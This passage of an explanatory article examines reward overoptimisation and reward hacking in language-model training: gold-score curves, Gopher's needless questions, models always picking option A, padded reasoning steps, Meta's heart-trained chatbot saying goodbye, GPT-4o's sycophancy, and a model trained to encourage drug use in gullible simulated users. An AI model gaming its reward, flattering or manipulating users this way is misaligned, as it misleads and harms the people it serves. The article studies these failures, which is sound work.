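R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to data, and their values differ between the two methods. Here α controls the curve's early rise, and β controls how strongly it bends downwards. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.

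If the best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25, then R = d − 0.25d². The slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| d | KL (nats) | Samples per prompt, n | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing the best of six responses gives three quarters of the maximum gain. Choosing from 22,000 gives no more gain than choosing from six, and choosing from 24 million gives none. In general, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the maximum gain.

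The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and bends down more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where the slope would be infinite.

The researchers chose the formulas for both curves by trying various ones and keeping those that fit, not by deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, well beyond the data used to choose it.

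### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the reward model isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and that quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore improves quality by only half as much as the scores rise, but more selection still helps, and the gold score never falls.

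Quality starts to fall only if the proxy becomes a worse guide to it as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The template summaries fit this account, since nobody would have written anything like them for the original comparisons.

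Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Despite their difference in size, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty let policies reach higher proxy scores at a given divergence, but not higher gold scores, so it worked no better than stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend on the settings they used, and Lambert still calls the penalty the main tool against overoptimisation in practice.

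Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning produces much more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, roughly ten times as much by Lambert's reading of the graphs. Some of the policy's drift is presumably unrelated to reward.

The experiment's largest limitation is that the gold model defines what counts as good. The experiment can therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people wanted. A gold model trained on the 2019 labellers' choices would probably have given copied summaries high scores, and the curves would not have revealed the problem.

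### What later work confirmed and changed

Later experiments found the same rise and fall with direct alignment methods, which adjust a policy to fit human choices without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too. But a curve quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the data don't show which formula is right. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reported that performance on Reddit summaries also fell when these methods let the policy drift.

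The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a written list of criteria. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that overoptimisation is remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

Optimising harder against a learned reward doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy score that always equals the true score plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so choosing the best of more samples can't systematically hurt. The paper also cites an analysis in which, depending on the conditions, quality can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The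 result depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of text that optimisation makes more common.

If unfamiliar text causes the fall, keeping the reward model up to date should help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrained the reward model on the same human choices during training, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was more likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chat without new labels.

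Another option is to collect new labels from each new policy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final gold score. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed that overoptimisation shrinks from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the base policy was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

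Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each possible response is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence of at most K nats, trained on M comparisons, can then beat the average response by at most roughly

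σ√(2 · min{K, log M})

The data limit the gain because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about the quality of any others. A policy therefore can't be expected to do better than the best of those 2M, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

This suggests allowing about log M nats of divergence for M comparisons, which is only 11 nats for 60,000. The limit grows slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, only about doubles it.

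To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. The best achievable gold score did grow in line with √log M, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, but didn't train any policies. Reinforcement learning uses divergence less efficiently, so 11 nats shouldn't be taken as a limit for an RLHF run.

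### Summaries that turned neutral

A policy can also lose something people value without showing signs of overoptimisation. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to summarise Reddit posts and news, and measured how much emotional tone varied between summaries. The variance in sentiment scores was 0.210 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 0.184, 0.121 and 0.073 after training with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, respectively.

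Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattened tone to the penalty, which they argue suppresses rarer words, including emotional ones. Their reason is that the weakest penalty flattened the tone least, whereas it should have flattened it most if too much optimisation were the cause.

That explanation seems to conflict with the penalty's effect. As the penalty grows, the optimal policy approaches the starting model, which uses emotional words at its usual rate. A strong enough penalty should therefore bring the variance back towards 0.210. This may require a penalty above 0.20, or training may have ended far from the optimum, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

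The paper also attributes about 82 percent of the negative pressure on emotional words to the penalty, but its own table doesn't support this. The table divides the effect of each part of the training objective into positive and negative shares. The negative share is 82 percent for the penalty and 58 percent for the reward model. Neither figure shows how much of the total negative pressure comes from the penalty.

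Krasitskii and colleagues obtained better evidence by relaxing the penalty for emotional words only, which raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. In a small check with 50 pairs of summaries, three annotators also found that some of the feeling had returned. The penalty therefore probably contributes to the loss, but the recovery was incomplete, and Krasitskii and colleagues suspect that the reward model also favours neutral wording.

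## Treating a means as an end

Asking a question is useful when the answer supplies missing information. In the Gopher experiment mentioned earlier, the model also asked questions when no information was missing, as though asking were part of the task. That habit came from a prompt, but a reward can produce similar ones. Developers and labellers often reward steps that usually lead to a good result, and a model may earn that reward without reaching the result.

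### Questions with nothing to find out

Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with ten dialogues, each about an expression with two unknowns. They then tested it on expressions with zero, one or three unknowns.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gopher correctly handled problems with one or three unknowns, but always asked at least one question before answering, even when there were no unknowns.

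All ten dialogues in the prompt fit both "ask for whatever you don't know, then answer" and "ask something, then answer", and none showed a case where the two rules differ. Gopher also succeeded with one and three unknowns, so it wasn't just copying a format with exactly two questions.

Later models may need training to learn when to ask questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out what a user is referring to. Without further training, an instruction-following model couldn't tell when a question was needed. One training method produced a model that asked questions in all of the ambiguous episodes and none of the unambiguous ones. Reinforcement learning could also make a model stop asking useful questions. In one run with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training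 episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the episodes that called for two or three.

Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which would still give detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, but OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have given such answers high scores.

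The forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, which accompanied the paper, proposes a test based on how the labellers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred a refusal, the model had learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Otherwise, the reward itself favoured the harmful answer. When asked, the InstructGPT researchers guessed that some labellers would have scored the harmful answers high and others low, so the case is unresolved.

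### Telling a wrong goal from a plain error

The Gopher test began as a guess that a model might learn to gather information for its own sake, and the test worked immediately. Other guesses failed, including one that one of the researchers describes in a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*. The team thought a model that summarised news articles might have learned that stating real-world facts is important, and might therefore invent some when summarising LessWrong essays that contained none.

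As far as the researcher could remember, the model sometimes made up facts, but the overall impression was that "it does weird stuff" without competently pursuing any wrong goal. The team tried many other ideas that never became good enough to publish. The published examples therefore show that goal misgeneralisation can happen in language models, but they give little evidence of how often it does.

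Invented facts alone can't show that a model treats a means as an end, because a confused model also invents facts. If the summariser had learned to include facts as an end in itself, it should have invented them mainly when the essay had none, while still summarising the rest of it well. Its mistakes should also have followed a rule that would have worked on news articles.

The rule "always ask at least once" predicts what Gopher does with new expressions, even if language models have no goals and Gopher merely matched a pattern badly. Nobody found a comparable rule for the summariser.

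In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on grade-school maths problems that they had turned into multiple-choice questions, with option A always the correct answer. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the format, but not on the reasoning. Every answer marked correct was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by choosing A as by solving the problem.

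The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems, each with the correct answer in a random position. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A about 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right. The same model got about 67 percent right when trained on shuffled answers instead.

The shortcut of choosing A explains much of Qwen's lost accuracy. In 29 percent of its responses, the reasoning ended with the right number but the model picked a wrong option, usually A. A judge model put the figure at 43 percent. If Qwen had kept all its ability and always chosen A, the figure would be about 50 percent, because it would solve 67 percent of the problems and the correct option would be B, C or D in three quarters of those. Both estimates are lower than that, so training may also have reduced the model's ability at maths.

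Swapping the options gave more direct evidence that the model was choosing by position, regardless of what the text said. On one prompt, it chose a harmful option over honest work in 84 percent of samples when the harmful option was A, and in none when it was B.

Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone doesn't explain this, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled answers repaired some models. But in two runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84 percent of the time on 50 questions from subjects other than maths. A developer who checked only the maths problems could have missed how much of the habit remained.

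Choosing A was only a side effect of being right, while Gopher's questions were a step towards the answer. But in both cases, the intended behaviour always appeared with something else in the training or the prompt.

### A small share of credit for the means

A reward can also misrepresent which things matter for their own sake. Marklund and colleagues call something a terminal goal if a person wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental goal if the person wants it as a means to something else. In their opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, which could be because she likes the taste or because she is thinking of her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for healthier ice cream in the second.

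Their main result concerns an environment with three states:

- In the common state, the agent earns 0. If it chooses to move, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal at each step.
- At the instrumental goal, it earns −1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the terminal goal, it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

The person wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving. If ε is 0.01 and M is 100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average, of which the agent spends 100 waiting in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per trip, or about 0.97 per step.

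The value of a state, V\*, is the reward a person can expect from that state onwards under the best policy, measured relative to that policy's average. A reward conflates means and ends if, apart from shifting or rescaling, it equals

(1 − w) · r + w · V\*

Here r is the true reward and w is the degree of conflation, which is more than 0 and at most 1. The table gives the three quantities for the example, with values shifted so that the common state is at 0.

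| State | True reward, r | Value, V\* | Mixed reward, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 8.8 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

The instrumental goal has a true reward of −1 but almost as much value as the terminal goal, because the terminal goal is one step away. Even a tenth of that value is a large reward to earn at every step. Under the mixed reward, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 8.8 per step, while one that keeps making round trips averages about 1.07. The best policy for the mixed reward is therefore to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, even though its true reward then averages −1 per step, the lowest possible. With these numbers, any w above roughly 0.02 has the same effect.

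Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, however small the degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best for the mixed reward has a true average of −1. For w = 0.1, their proof requires only that M exceed 900 and ε be below about 0.033, and the worked example shows that a much smaller M can be enough.

The result occurs only in environments where the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often but can remain in, or keep returning to, states that have high value but a reward well below average. If ε were 0.5 in the example, the wait would be short and the same w of 0.1 would do no harm. Staying would earn about 4 per step, and making round trips would earn about 25.

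Ordinary reward learning can produce the conflation by itself. This can happen when people compare single steps and consider what each will lead to, but the learning method assumes they care only about the reward received so far. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state environment with ε at 0.01, this produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. If people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

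Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high when the agent was about to succeed.

### From three states to a written response

The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work and expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. Their example closest to text is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from professional transcripts might credit each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could get more reward by asking patients to resist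 for just one minute at a time, indefinitely.

That therapist would need to earn reward over many sessions. In text-only training, an episode usually ends after one response, so the policy has no later sessions in which to collect credit. But a version of the problem can still arise within one response if the reward adds up credits, the policy can repeat the means, and the end counts only once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader gives 10 points for a clear explanation and 0.2 for each example. If a response has room for either the explanation or 60 examples, the examples score higher, 12 points to 10. Leaving out the explanation raises the score whenever more than 50 examples fit. If the grader counts at most 40 examples, they can't score more than 8 points, so leaving out the explanation no longer raises the score.

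If both fit, the policy earns the most reward by writing the explanation and filling the remaining space with examples. A limit of 40 then reduces the padding, but some of it still earns reward. A reward model that scores the whole response might avoid both problems by giving a low score to 60 examples that don't explain anything.

Some real rewards add up credits in this way. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training commonly adds the scores together. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems using both this kind of reward and a reward for correct answers. The model learned to write many short, useless steps. One solution, which scored 146.42 in total, began with the steps "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97). As solutions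 grew longer, some steps contained only a single word or an emoji. The model was less accurate after training than one trained only on whether its answers were correct.

The researchers tried two remedies, Clip and Delta, and both stabilised training. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and treats any positive result as zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and one that scores 0.12 loses 0.38, so extra steps can never raise the total. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores. Most of the terms cancel in the sum, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model writes.

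Limiting the total step score doesn't guarantee that the model will achieve the intended goal. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding up step scores taught models to write preliminary thinking and never solve the problem. Thinking steps scored well, while attempts at a solution risked losing points for mistakes. Training collapsed at training step 25. When the researchers instead scored each response by its worst step, training stayed stable for much longer, but around training step 270 the model began to exploit the reward again by writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing.

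Cheng and colleagues explain that their reward model's score for a step didn't take into account that the response ended there. Judging a response by its worst step doesn't help, because a polite remark contains no mathematical mistake. Checking the final answer helped, even though the researchers supplied correct answers for only a tenth of the problems. Training remained stable, and the average score on five maths benchmarks rose to 53.3 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for the best model trained on step scores alone.

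Some rewards make credit for the means depend on reaching the end. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties the reward for each step to the final outcome, and reports that this prevented the repetitive output and falling accuracy that two other step-based rewards produced. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) gives a bonus for asking clarifying questions only if the final answer is correct. The bonus is multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1), where n is the number of questions asked and N is the maximum. With N at 5, the factor is 1 for one question, 0.5 for three and 0 for five. After the first question, asking another increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer enough to outweigh the smaller bonus.

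## Chatbots rewarded for users' approval

Many chatbots let people mark a reply with a thumb or a heart, and developers can turn those marks into a reward. The marks are easy to collect, and they come from the people the chatbot is supposed to help. A mark suggests that a reply helped, but people also leave marks for other reasons. Meta and OpenAI have both described training chatbots on this kind of approval. Meta's chatbot began saying goodbye too early, and OpenAI's began flattering people.

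### Predicting a heart

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart emoji, and they do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts as a reward.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who leave them tend to come back. The odds that a user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher when the share of their first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, and 5 percent higher for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is only a correlation. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably leave hearts and also return, so a policy that collects more hearts won't necessarily bring more people back.

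The reward model learned from a million logged examples, each containing a message, up to ten turns of earlier conversation and a label for whether the message got a heart. Hearts are so rare that the researchers oversampled messages with them to a tenth of the data. On new conversations, the model scored a message with a heart above one without about 85 percent of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, which people seldom give a heart.

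Han and colleagues then trained three policies from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 for the baseline policy, 0.1 for the moderate one and 0.3 for the aggressive one. For each prompt, the policy wrote four responses and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty.

No users took part in this training, so it counts as text-only. Users interacted with the policies only after training, in a live test with at least a million prompts for each policy.

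### More hearts and more goodbyes

| Policy | Weight on hearts | Average predicted heart score | Live hearts, change from baseline | Helpfulness score | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The aggressive policy produced 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The moderate policy's gain is less certain, with a margin of error from just under 1 percent to about 19 percent.

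Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 percent under the moderate policy and 16 percent under the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward score's zero point is arbitrary. Differences between scores are more meaningful because the helpfulness model learned from pairwise choices, so a gap of d implies that the higher-scoring reply wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The aggressive policy scored 0.25 below the baseline, which suggests that labellers would prefer the baseline's reply about 56 percent of the time, a noticeable but limited loss.

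The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive policy keeps saying "bye".

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive policy, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself in this way. But the habit seems to have started earlier, since the moderate policy had more than 60 percent of the aggressive policy's increase in "bye" with about a third of its gain in hearts.

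### Where the goodbyes came from

People often leave a heart to close a conversation warmly. In the reward model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. A user who was satisfied with the conversation may say goodbye and then put a heart on the chatbot's farewell only because it is the last message.

The reward model's input included the earlier conversation, so it could have learned that a farewell is appropriate only when the user is leaving. But earlier chatbots presumably rarely said goodbye to someone who had just said hello, so the data would have contained few examples of this mistake.

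The length of an episode probably mattered too, because training scored one reply at a time. The policy lost no reward by ending a conversation, and a question got no credit for leading to a better answer one turn later. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper, reports a similar bias in thumbs-up data. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and then reacted to the final answer, so models trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions.

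The farewells can account for very little of the 28 percent rise in hearts. The aggressive policy added "bye" to only about 2 percent more messages, so even if the word doubled a message's chance of a heart, hearts would rise by only about 2 percent. Most of the rise presumably came from the warmer tone, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The goodbyes are the easiest part of the change to count, but removing them would leave most of the reward's effect in place.

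### Why accurate prediction didn't prevent the hack

Before training on the predicted hearts, Han and colleagues checked the reward model against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged its scores for each version's replies to 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared the averages with the changes in hearts when Meta tested those versions on users. The correlation was 0.95. They concluded that Meta could use the score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would make users less happy.

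However, none of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. Their replies differed for other reasons, so the test showed how well the reward model scored ordinary replies, but couldn't show how it would score replies from a policy trained to maximize that score. An average over thousands of prompts can also hide a fault that affects only a few replies in a hundred.

The prediction also held up fairly well after training. The average predicted score rose by 18 percent for the moderate policy and 33 percent for the aggressive one, compared with live increases of 10 and 28 percent. With the overoptimised summaries, by contrast, people's preferences fell while the reward model's predictions rose. Meta's policies got more hearts, but that didn't mean the conversations were more helpful. Even a reward model that predicted hearts perfectly would have rewarded the warmer tone, regardless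 of its effect on helpfulness.

The farewells to users who weren't leaving may be a separate problem. If users left hearts on them, hearts were a poor signal to train on. If users ignored them, the reward model wrongly predicted hearts, and better training data might fix that error. Meta could find out which happened by counting the hearts on these farewells, but the paper doesn't report that count.

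### Meta's remedies

Han and colleagues tested only one remedy, which was to try several weights and choose a modest one. They preferred the moderate policy, which still produced "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. For later work, they suggest stronger reward models, cleaner data, firm constraints during training, and other signals such as trust or whether users return.

They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In their experiment each reward had its own set of prompts, so on the prompts used for hearts, nothing penalised a goodbye for being unhelpful. Under this rule, a farewell to someone who has just said hello would fail the helpfulness test and earn nothing, while a farewell to someone going to bed would pass. The bonus for clarifying questions described earlier works similarly, since a model got it only if its final answer was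 correct. But a helpfulness model is less reliable than an answer key and might reward a reply that is warm but wrong. Nobody at Meta has reported testing the idea.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a more cautious approach, used across 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes, but judged them unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Thumbs-up had the same fault as hearts, because users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "have a good night" are common.

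Version 12 also went badly. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. One trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7 percent. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues now treat such a disagreement between reward models, or any win rate above 65 percent, as a warning. They use predicted user signals only to help rank sampled replies, and they train the next model to imitate the best ones. This still selects for approval, but they report that it keeps the optimisation within safer limits.

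### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Over the weekend it became clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

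In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

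Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply gets the higher total, 1.06 to 0.98. If the weight is 0.5, the flattering reply does, 1.25 to 1.15. The candid reply still leads by 0.2 on the primary reward, but the flattering reply now gains 0.3 more from the thumbs-up score.

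The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is weaker than that in Meta's case. Meta compared three policies that differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its account an early assessment, and published neither the reward weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. The thumbs reward plausibly contributed, but how much is unknown.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to share the reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

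Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned to revise its use of feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction. It didn't say whether it would keep the thumbs reward. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, cites OpenAI's own targeted tests, in which the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to under 6 percent for GPT-5.

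### How flattery differs from misplaced text

Flattery is harder to detect than a goodbye in reply to a greeting or a wedding in a police story. Anyone reading those replies can see that something is wrong, and a developer can search for the out-of-place word, as with the goblins that later appeared in GPT-5 models' replies. Flattery responds to what the user said, so it has no fixed vocabulary and can look reasonable in any single conversation. To detect it, a tester usually has to know the right answer or change something that shouldn't matter, for instance by submitting the same essay twice and claiming to be its author in only one of the submissions.

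People also object less to sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality than others and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Collecting more ratings of this kind would therefore not correct the reward.

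Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and measured its accuracy when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The model was 81.9 percent accurate when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 percent with no special instructions and 8.7 percent when told to flatter strongly. In studies with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

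So users may lower their ratings for disagreement more than they raise them for extra flattery. But each version had only about 50 raters in each study, so the studies could have missed a small preference for flattery. Reinforcement learning can exploit even much smaller preferences. No study of this size could have detected a difference as small as Meta's 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

A model can also learn to flatter only the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one text-only setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to give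 the rest appropriate advice. The prompts included hints about which users were gullible or dependent, so the model could identify them more easily than it might in real conversations. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

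## Why GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The model was using the creatures in metaphors, which seemed harmless at the time.

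The habit grew over the next few releases until OpenAI traced it to a reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) is a short post without raw data, but it describes an investigation that required the developer's own training records.

### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) to their conversations. The "Nerdy" prompt instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. After a larger rise in creature words with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin".

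Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins at about 26.7 times the overall average rate (66.7/2.5), and all other responses mentioned them at about 0.34 times that rate (33.3/97.5). On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses did.

OpenAI argued that the goblin mentions would have been spread more evenly if they came from a general internet trend. But people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and a prompt that asks for playful language will produce playful metaphors even if nothing went wrong in training.

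The change over time is harder to explain in those ways. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports figures from OpenAI's chart showing that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881 percent (about 40-fold) under Nerdy, 737 percent under Quirky, 265 percent under Friendly and 64 percent under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional. If these are rates per response, and mentions outside Nerdy grew 1.6- to 2-fold overall, then goblins were only three or four times as common in GPT-5.2's Nerdy responses as in its other responses. The prompt and its audience could easily explain a gap of that size, but probably not its growth to 78-fold.

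### Comparing outputs under each reward

OpenAI suspected that training models to follow personality instructions had caused the goblin mentions. With help from Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared the scores from each reward for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores for outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The outputs had to come from the same task because a question about folklore would lead to more mentions of goblins than a question about tax, and its answers might also score differently for unrelated reasons.

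The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit because it tended to score outputs with creature words higher than those without in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the preference was. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2 percent is 21, with the reward favouring the creature words in 16 of them. A reward with no preference would favour those words in at least 16 of 21 independent datasets only about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

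The preference needn't have been large. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a rare kind of text becomes 40 times as common if its reward is higher by about 3.7β. At a β of 0.1, that is 0.37, or about a third of a standard deviation if the reward is scaled as Ziegler and colleagues scaled theirs. OpenAI hasn't published its own β, so this is only an illustration.

Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so the comparison can't show that the word itself earned the extra points. This hardly matters for explaining why goblins spread, since outputs containing the word scored higher either way, but it matters more for the repair. If whimsical metaphors in general earned the points, a reward that merely ignored goblins might lead the model to mention some other creature instead.

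A stricter test would change only the word and score the output again. *Not X, but When* (2026) applies this test to a construction that language models overuse in Mandarin, comparing each answer's score with those of minimally edited versions. Several reward models scored versions with the construction higher even when general quality was similar.

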